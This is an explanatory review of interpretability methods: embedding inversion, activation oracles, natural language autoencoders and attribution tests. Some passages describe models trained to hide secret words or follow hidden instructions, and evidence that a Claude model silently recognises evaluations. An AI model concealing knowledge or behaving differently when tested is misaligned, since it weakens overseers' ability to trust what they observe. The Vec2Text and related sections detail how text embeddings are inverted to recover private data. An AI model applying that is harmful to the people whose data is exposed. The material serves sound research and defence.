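A label based on the five strongest examples may not fit the rest. A direction could respond most strongly to papers on black holes and weakly to any paper that mentions X-rays. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling doesn't use the full range of activations. Their prediction test partly addresses this, since it randomly samples abstracts that activate the direction.

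However, half of the abstracts in that test activate the direction, while in the smallest dictionary an average direction is active for only about 0.5% of abstracts. Suppose a label fits every abstract that activates the direction and also 5% of those that don't. Predictions based on the label would be right for all six test abstracts 86% of the time. But in the full collection, about nine in ten of the abstracts that fit the label would not activate the direction.

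Jiang and colleagues draw their labelling examples at random from all the active texts instead of using the strongest. For important findings, they also write new labels and have a language model check the documents for the claimed property. This makes their conclusions about the documents more reliable, even if some original labels were wrong.

### What does the residual contain?

SpLiCE's reconstructions keep most of CLIP's accuracy but are often no closer to the original vectors, by cosine similarity, than reconstructions from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is mostly "non-semantic" information, such as camera angle or lighting. The classification results partly support this, but they show only that the missing part isn't needed to tell the tested classes apart. A hospital's name printed on an X-ray, for instance, could be in the missing part and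 still determine which image a search returns.

Even a fairly small residual can affect similarity. Suppose two abstracts have the same active directions and activations, and the residual makes up 23% of each vector's squared length, as in the least accurate dictionary of O'Neill and colleagues. Their reconstructions have a similarity of 1. If the residuals are unrelated to each other and at right angles to the reconstructions, the original vectors have a similarity of only 0.77, and the dictionary can't explain the difference. To find out what is missing, one could train a classifier on the residuals alone and see which properties it can still predict.

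## Can a representation be turned back into an input or into words?

Splitting a vector into named directions leaves part of it unexplained. Researchers can instead work with the whole vector, either by reconstructing inputs that an encoder would turn into the same vector or by having a language model describe it in words.

### Reconstructing an image by optimisation

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the noise had almost the same representation as a chosen photograph. If Φ(x) is the representation of an image x and Φ₀ is the one to invert, they minimise

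‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ × R(x)

The first term measures the mismatch between the two representations. R is an image prior, which penalises images that don't look like photographs. Here it penalises extreme pixel values and large differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight.

The prior matters because many images can share a representation. Suppose an encoder returns only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, and the sum is 2. The images (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all match. The representation determines only the total, and the prior's penalty on differences selects the even split (1, 1), even if the original was (2, 0).

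Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from their representations at every layer of an early image classifier. The reconstruction's representation rarely differed from the original's by more than 20% of the average distance between two photographs' representations. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were fuzzy but faithful copies. Reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from the last layers showed several flamingos or parts of flamingos, in different places and sizes, so these layers contain little information about position.

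With a strong prior, the average mismatch at the final layer was 8.5%. A weak prior lowered it to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled photographs. Much of a reconstruction's realism therefore comes from the prior, and some very unnatural images would produce nearly the same representation in the network as the original.

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to turn representations into images. It recovered colours and rough outlines even from a classifier's class probabilities. But a network that returns one image per vector doesn't show which details came from the vector and which the network filled in.

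### What stays the same across reconstructions

To separate the two, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, generate many images from the same vector. Their method, RCDM, uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. During training, the network h receives an image x with added noise ε, together with the representation s of the clean image, and has to predict the noise. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), which later used RCDM, gives the training loss as

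‖h(x + ε, s) − ε‖

Afterwards, the model generates an image from pure noise and the vector alone, and different noise leads to different images. Details that stay the same across the images are probably in the vector, and details that vary are probably missing from it. If a hospital's name appeared in every reconstruction of an X-ray, for example, the vector would very likely contain it.

Bordes and colleagues used RCDM to study encoders such as SimCLR, which are trained with a small network on top called a projector. Engineers usually discard the projector after training. Reconstructions from the encoder's 2,048 output numbers preserved an animal's pose and size, while those from the projector's output varied much more. Classifying ImageNet photographs from the projector's output was also 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate than from the encoder's.

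Although SimCLR is trained on images with distorted colours, reconstructions from the encoder's output still showed whether the original image was in colour and which colours were in the background. The output of the projector, which engineers discard after training, seemed to have lost both, so the training removes colour information mainly at that stage.

A detail can also stay the same because it is common in the diffusion model's training data. If nearly all the goldfish in that data were orange, the model's goldfish reconstructions will be orange even when the vector contains no information about colour. The colour experiment avoids this problem because Bordes and colleagues changed the original photograph and checked whether the reconstructions changed with it.

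They also encoded the generated images and compared them with 50,000 photographs. For four encoders trained without labels, the original was nearly always the closest match, with an average rank between 1.00 and 1.16. For an encoder trained with labels, the average rank was 5.65, so its reconstructions are a less reliable guide to what its vectors contain.

### Recovering a text from its embedding

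Text is harder to reconstruct by small adjustments, because a word can't change by 1%. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, use a loop of guessing and correcting, called Vec2Text:

1. A trained model writes a first guess from the embedding.
2. The embedding model encodes the guess.
3. A second trained model receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the words of the guess. It writes a corrected text.
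4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

In one example, the original sentence gives the birth date and birthplace of Nabo Gass, a German painter. The first guess had the right name but the wrong date and town, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the target embedding. The second guess had the right month and year, the third lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly.

The share of texts that Vec2Text recovered exactly depended on their length and on the amount of searching:

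| Embedding model and average text length | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds, several candidates per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002, 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI ada-002, 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The recovered details come mostly from the embedding, although a language model can write plausible sentences without one. Morris and colleagues found that the starting point hardly mattered, with 50.0% exact matches after 20 rounds from random tokens and 51.6% from the usual first guess. But a corrector that never received the embeddings of its own guesses reached only 4.2% after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for one that did.

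Even inexact reconstructions can reveal private information. Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of the full names in a set of clinical notes with invented patient names, although they recovered only 26% of the notes exactly.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results, confirmed that the method is sensitive to text length, and recovered some password-like strings, which have no clear meaning. Elaasar and Lopes tested newer commercial models on texts of 60 to 80 characters in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026). They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capital letters. The same attack recovered only 14.8% and 11.1% from GTR-base. These rates are not comparable with the 92% above, because Elaasar and Lopes used at most five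 rounds and one candidate per round. Many health questions also begin with the same few words, which may make them easier to recover.

Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which needs only a small number of leaked embeddings to learn a linear map from the victim's embedding space to the attacker's. Zero2Text needs no leaked embeddings or advance training. It learns the map between the two spaces during the attack, while a language model proposes sentences.

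Simple defences can still work. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the embeddings lowered search quality by about 2% but cut the reconstructions' word overlap with the originals to 13% of its former level. They had not trained their attack on noisy embeddings, though, and an attacker who did might recover more. Seputis and colleagues report that storing each number less precisely also helps.

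### Asking a language model about a vector

Vec2Text returns the original text, but researchers may want to know what information a language model has derived from it. To find out, they study the model's activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods that insert an activation into a second prompt. An engineer runs a model on a text, copies one activation and substitutes it for a token's activation in a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The engineer then reads the model's completion as a description of the copied activation. If the same model processes both the text and the prompt, it needs no extra training.

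LatentQA trains the answering model instead. The training data come from conversations in which an assistant follows an instruction, such as "talk like a pirate". The answering model receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on more varied data. They combined LatentQA's questions with yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. This made about a million examples. To insert a vector v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

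h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the oracle receives h plus one fifth of v. Without this scaling, an unusually long vector could outweigh everything else at that position.

One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another test, a model followed a hidden, encoded instruction, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. But the oracle is often wrong, and it was not trained to say when it is unsure.

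### Does the answer come from the vector?

If the original text mentions the United States and the question is about the country's currency, the answering model could recover the words "United States" from the activation and supply "dollar" from its own training. The answer would then reveal nothing about what the target model has learned.

Li and colleagues tested this with three controls. In the first, they gave the answering model the original text and no activations. On six kinds of factual question, Llama 3 was right 64% of the time from the text alone, as often as with LatentQA training and activations. Patchscopes was right 38% of the time.

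They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then asked the questions about the reconstruction. When given activations from every token, this method matched LatentQA on most of the six kinds of question. A good score on these questions therefore requires only that the activations contain the input text.

In the third control, Li and colleagues taught facts about invented people to the target model but not to the answering model. The LatentQA model gave the right country 72% of the time when a person's name suggested it, but 3% of the time after the researchers shuffled the facts so that names gave no clue. With invented countries, foods and sports, both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on every attribute.

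They then reversed the experiment by teaching the facts only to the answering model, so the target's activations could not contain them. The LatentQA model still gave answers matching those facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the answering model seems to have recovered the name from the activations and supplied the facts from its own training.

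Karvonen and colleagues got somewhat better results on a similar test. Their oracles for three open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained models given the same activations. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. None of the oracles had learned the facts, so some of this information probably came from the activations.

An oracle might score low on this test even if it reads vectors well. The open target models could answer more than 80% of open questions about the invented people, but a model may retrieve a person's favourite food from its weights only when someone asks for it. The activations for "My name is Maria Silva" might therefore not contain that food.

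A stricter control keeps the text the same and changes the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives identical messages to three models with different secret words. If the descriptions name the right word for each model, that information can't have come from the text. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps a list of candidate answers fixed, swaps the activation for another and checks whether the candidates' ranking changes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improving the oracles, for instance by giving them activations from several layers and training them on text that the target model wrote.

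### Descriptions that can be turned back into vectors

Activation Oracles need training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) removes this requirement by using an autoencoder whose middle layer is ordinary text. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words. Another, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

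The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If the two errors are 0.3 and 1, the score is 0.7. Both models start as copies of the target model and first train on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training on activations from a large collection of texts, about 95% of them similar to pretraining data, raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

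A high score doesn't show that the descriptions mean what they appear to mean, because the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

However, a high score doesn't rule out text recovery. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's early layers, so a description that repeated the original text would probably let it compute nearly the same activation. Some descriptions did quote the text, but they contain fewer than 500 tokens, and the texts were often too long to repeat in full. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that researchers validate released autoencoders using the same quantity the autoencoders were trained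 to improve.

The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Removing a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

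They also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognises when it is taking a test. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was the same or lower when they made the prompts more realistic.

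*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that these results don't show that the model believes it is being tested. The activation might represent only that the prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark, and more realistic prompts would change that too.

Researchers have since applied the method to smaller open models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions reveal things that Qwen3-8B doesn't state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. As a control, it also asks Qwen3-8B directly, using 32 different wordings. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from those of a retrained copy and describes the difference. These descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models trained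 to hide one, but did worse than the best existing methods at detecting a broader kind of misbehaviour that can follow from narrow training.

### Recovering information doesn't show that the model uses it

Suppose an encoder receives two whole numbers from 0 to 9 and returns x₁ + 0.001 × x₂. For the inputs 3 and 7 it returns 3.007, from which anyone can recover both. But if the next step only checks whether the output exceeds 4.5, the second number never affects the result.

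Language models similarly preserve far more of their input than they need. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) gives a method for recovering a prompt exactly from a model's hidden states without training an inverter. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that this is possible because, under conditions that GPT-2 meets, two different prompts never produce the same full set of hidden states. Every word of the prompt can therefore be recovered, including words that make no practical difference to the model's answer.

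Finding out what information a model uses requires changing that information and observing the effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet. The first line ends in "grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 ended the second with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced words such as "rabbit" and "carrots" in the description with "mouse" and "cheese", turned both versions into vectors with the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the change worked cleanly only about half the time.

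The added vector might have made the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model was planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. This is better evidence that the model uses the information about the reward. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

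Likewise, reconstructing a hospital's name from the chest X-ray encoder's 512 numbers would show that the vector contains the name, but not that the search for similar X-rays uses it. To test that, an engineer could cover the name in the query image and see whether the system returns different matches.

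## Can these explanations be trusted, and what have they revealed?

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images, treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because of their printed annotations. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recounts that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because it was reading cues in the questioner's posture. Researchers now use its name for models that reach correct answers for the wrong reasons.

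Kauffmann and colleagues imitated the early months of the pandemic, when COVID X-rays were scarce, by combining two collections. One had 2,597 X-rays without COVID, all from one hospital, and the other, a GitHub collection from many sources, had 342 with COVID and 193 without. A simple classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's vectors reached 88.6% accuracy when images with and without COVID were weighted equally. But it wrongly reported COVID in 10 of the 25 COVID-free test images from GitHub (a false positive rate of 40%) and in none of the 45 from the hospital. With only 25 images, the true GitHub rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%.

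BiLRP, which scores pairs of regions from two images, attributed the similarity between COVID X-rays to the annotations instead of the lungs. Kauffmann and colleagues think this reliance on annotations explains the classifier's false alarms on COVID-free images from GitHub. About 94% of the COVID-free training images came from the hospital, and the classifier treated annotations in their top right corner as evidence against COVID. The COVID-free images from GitHub had different annotations, so they lacked this evidence. Comparing accuracy on the two collections also reveals the problem, but unlike BiLRP, it requires knowing where each image came from.

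The collections may also differ in other ways, such as the equipment used, so the heatmaps don't prove that the text caused the errors. Erasing the annotations and encoding the images again would test this directly. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes two similar checks on other models. Covering the lungs did not affect the performance of some COVID classifiers, and a system for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech was nearly 100% accurate using only the silent parts of the recordings.

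### Logos and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues also examined the general-purpose encoders CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Barlow Twins learns from altered copies of images, much as SimCLR does. In a comparison of two photographs of garbage trucks, BiLRP showed that CLIP relied on a logo in the corner of both, while the other encoders relied on the trucks.

They then trained classifiers on each encoder's vectors to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and added a similar logo to every test image. CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and in 55% of its errors it called another vehicle a garbage truck. The other two encoders' accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. Nothing else in the images had changed, so this is strong evidence that CLIP relied on the logo.

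The repair to CLIP removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. Removing five raised accuracy on the images with logos to 85.0% without lowering it on the original images. Removing 20 lowered accuracy to 81.2% on both. The repair might also hurt tasks that require reading, such as recognising a street sign.

In photographs of fish, BiLRP showed all three encoders relying on the people holding them. The researchers tested classifiers for 16 kinds of fish on photographs with people, weighting the classes so that a person's presence no longer helped to identify the fish:

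| Encoder | All photographs | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Network trained with labels | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

Every model did worse on both subsets than on the full set. An ordinary average over the full set would lie between the averages for the two subsets, so the weighting must account for part of the drop. Even so, Barlow Twins did much worse on photographs with people than on those without. SimCLR's accuracy was about the same on both subsets. But for both encoders, more than 70% of the errors on photographs with people were guesses of the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55% for the network trained with labels.

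Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. Two crops of one photograph often contain the same person, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins can match the crops using the person instead of the fish. CLIP matches images with captions, and text printed in the image often helps with that. But CLIP was also trained on different images from the other two, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

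### A defect detector that relied on noise

The same study covered anomaly detectors, which learn from pictures of normal products and flag anything unusual. One of them, D2Neighbors, scores a picture by its squared distance from the most similar normal pictures. LRP divides this score first among the normal pictures, giving the most to the nearest, and then among the pixels.

Kauffmann and colleagues also split the score among the picture's frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies fine grain. Their method converts the picture to frequencies and back before passing it to the detector, which leaves the score unchanged but allows it to be explained in terms of those frequencies.

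Suppose a picture has two pixels, which differ from the nearest normal picture by 3 and 1. The anomaly score is 3² + 1² = 10, with 9 from the first pixel and 1 from the second. The difference (3, 1) is also the sum of a low-frequency part, (2, 2), which is shared by both pixels, and a high-frequency part, (1, −1), which is the contrast between them. Their squared lengths, 8 and 2, are their contributions to the score. If smoother image processing removes the contrast, the score falls to 8, and a detector with a threshold of 9 misses the defect.

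Something similar happened with pictures of bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but some of the score came from high-frequency details such as wood grain and toothbrush bristles. When the researchers switched to resizing software that smooths images, the share of defects D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the pictures were less noisy.

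They fixed this by blurring every picture, both in training and in use. These are the F1 scores, which combine missed defects and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect detector:

| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blurring | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blurring | 0.97 | 0.96 |

PatchCore compares features from a trained network instead of raw pixels, so the problem isn't limited to simple detectors. But smoothing lowered the anomaly scores of all the pictures, so lowering the threshold might have caught some of the missed defects without smoothing.

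Kauffmann and colleagues report no repair for the X-ray or fish encoders, but they argue for repairing encoders directly because one repair can help every classifier built on them. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, which announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, similarly describes such encoders as a single point of failure.

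### Would a heatmap have highlighted the text anyway?

Some heatmaps may highlight printed text only because it is bright and has sharp edges. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

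The first network had learned to use the watermark. Its classification score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer helped to tell dogs from cats. Yet all five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average attribution score per pixel for every network. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's attribution score, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

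A watermark that is unrelated to the animal can still help a network identify it. Suppose one pixel's brightness is x₁ = fur + watermark and another's is x₂ = watermark. Then x₁ − x₂ gives the fur term exactly, so the model needs x₂ even though x₂ alone reveals nothing about the animal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such a feature a suppressor and criticises popular attribution methods for giving it credit. The credit is correct as a description of what the model uses, and it misleads only if readers take it as evidence that the watermark is related to the animal.

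Watermarks affected even the network trained without them. Its performance fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one, so some of the score that the watermark received was justified.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour encoding, so that larger numbers meant darker pixels. The networks were just as accurate, but several methods, including Integrated Gradients, now tended to assign less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark. Zero means black in the usual encoding and white in the reversed one, so a method that measures pixels from zero will favour bright pixels in the first and dark pixels in the second.

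These results weaken the X-ray evidence for the Clever Hans effect, although Clark and colleagues studied class scores rather than BiLRP. The truck evidence is more convincing because the logo was prominent in CLIP's explanation but not in the other encoders' explanations, and adding the logo substantially changed only CLIP's accuracy.

### What a complete explanation can leave out

Completeness doesn't ensure that a score shows what would happen if a feature changed. For example, the single-feature models A(x) = x² − x and B(x) = x − x² both return 0 at the input x = 1 and at the baseline x = 0, so any method that satisfies completeness gives the feature a score of 0 in both. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

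Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this is a general problem. Their main theorem covers methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, this linearity requires each feature's score to depend only on its own function.

The theorem requires that the baseline include values outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the possible models be flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that range, as neural networks usually are. Someone who sees only the scores then can't reliably do better than guessing how the model responds to a change in a feature. For example, if a rule has at least an 80% chance of flagging each model that depends on the feature, it must also have at least an 80% chance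 of flagging some model that doesn't.

The proof generalises the example above. The score depends on the model's behaviour all the way to the baseline, so changing the function outside the range of interest can give the score any desired value.

This result concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. In almost every case, scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the effects hardly better than chance. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image experiments changed one pixel at a time, and most people who look at a heatmap care about larger regions.

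Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the change of interest directly. In one example, they ask whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 model runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Covering a hospital's name and searching again takes only one extra run, but it tests only that one change.

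### Does a similarity target avoid the problem?

The theorem concerns ordinary model outputs, but much of its argument also applies to similarity. Suppose an encoder returns a vector of length one at an angle θ, and a reference image's vector is at 90°. Their cosine similarity is sin θ. If one encoder has θ = x² − x and another has θ = x − x², the feature x again scores 0 for both at x = 1, but a small increase in x raises the first similarity and lowers the second. COCOA's comparisons with a corpus have the same weakness.

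Cosine similarity to the input's own vector starts at its maximum, so changing a feature can only lower it or leave it the same. A feature's score still may not show whether a small change would lower the similarity. For example, two encoders might both place the input at 0° and the baseline at 60°, which gives the feature a score of 1 − cos 60° = 0.5 in each. If the vector turns only near the baseline in one encoder and only near the input in the other, only the second encoder would respond to a small change in the input.

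Scoring pairs of features doesn't solve this. When each input has only one feature, the pair score from integrated Jacobians depends only on the vectors of the two inputs and their baselines.

Explanations can be more informative when more is known about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the predictions the model could otherwise make on other inputs. They prove that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but becomes informative if there are limits on how steep the function is and how fast its slope changes. SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a known maximum depth. These results are for tabular data, but they suggest reporting how stable a model is alongside its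 explanation.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions when just one group of features is correlated. It recommends scoring groups of features instead.

### Inputs that never occur

Many explanation methods evaluate the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, and one model returns the first sensor's reading, x₁, while another returns the second's, x₂. The models agree on every real input. But SHAP mixes readings from different cases, such as x₁ = 3 with x₂ = 7, so it attributes the first model's output entirely to the first sensor and the second model's output entirely to the second.

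Günther and colleagues prove a similar result. When two features are always equal, the SHAP scores for a certain family of models can carry no information about the models' predictions on real data, because the scores also depend on feature combinations that never occur. Whether this matters depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who cares only about normal operation would treat two models that differ only on those combinations as identical, but an engineer worried about a broken sensor would want to know which of the two features the model uses.

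The problem is harder to avoid with images. As in deletion tests, an encoder may respond to a grey patch over a lung rather than to the lung's absence. Comparing several ways of filling the gap can help separate these effects. If the vector moves just as far when the lung is blurred or replaced with another patient's healthy lung, the grey colour is probably not the main cause.

### Randomising the network

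If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network's trained weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, notes that some widely used methods produced heatmaps that did not depend on the weights or the training data. Deng and colleagues cite a proof that two older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, mainly recover the input image instead of reflecting how the network made its decision.

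Failing this test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it proves little. For example, a program that used the weights only to generate random scores would pass, because its heatmap would change completely when the weights were randomised.

It also isn't obvious how much a heatmap should change when a network is randomised. *Signal or noise?* studied networks that classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Networks trained on the same data from different random starts all performed well, yet their heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.52. These differences could be noise in the explanations, or the networks could rely on different parts of the signal. Either way, a correlation of 0.5 between the heatmaps of a trained and a randomised network would be about the same as the average between two good networks.

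### How a threshold can change the winner

Another common test compares a heatmap with an outline drawn around the relevant object. The experimenter first has to choose a threshold above which a pixel counts as highlighted. Aksoy tested seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions and measured the overlap between the highlighted area and the lesion. These are the results for four of them:

| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.7 | Area under the curve |
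|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 0.198 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

LIME ranks fourth of the seven at the lower threshold and first at the higher one. Its score stays the same, while the highlighted areas of the other methods shrink as the threshold rises. Aksoy therefore recommends plotting the overlap at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and reporting the area under the curve. XRAI, which scores whole regions using Integrated Gradients, ranks first by this measure.

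This removes the need to choose a threshold. But like the brightest-point test for object detectors, it still penalises a faithful heatmap when the network relies on something outside the outline, such as a ruler next to the lesion.

### What tests with people can show

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications and sorted their automatic measures of explanation quality into 41 groups. They found no agreed standard, and many studies still support a method with a few selected images. When two measures disagree, researchers can't easily tell which is right because they have no true explanations to compare against.

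Asking people to judge a heatmap doesn't show whether it is accurate either. If a classifier correctly recognises a bird but the heatmap highlights a branch, a viewer can't tell whether the network relies on the branch or the heatmap is wrong. A heatmap that highlights the bird can also mislead if the network actually relies on the branch. Dembinsky and colleagues add that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely.

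People are still the best judges of whether an explanation helps them do something. The RELAX study measured only which heatmaps people preferred, not whether they helped people find a fault. A more useful experiment would have people look for a known fault in an encoder, such as CLIP's reliance on logos. One group would see BiLRP's explanations, and the other only pairs of images that the encoder rates as similar. The second group might also do well, since anyone who notices that the closest matches all share a logo could guess the reason.
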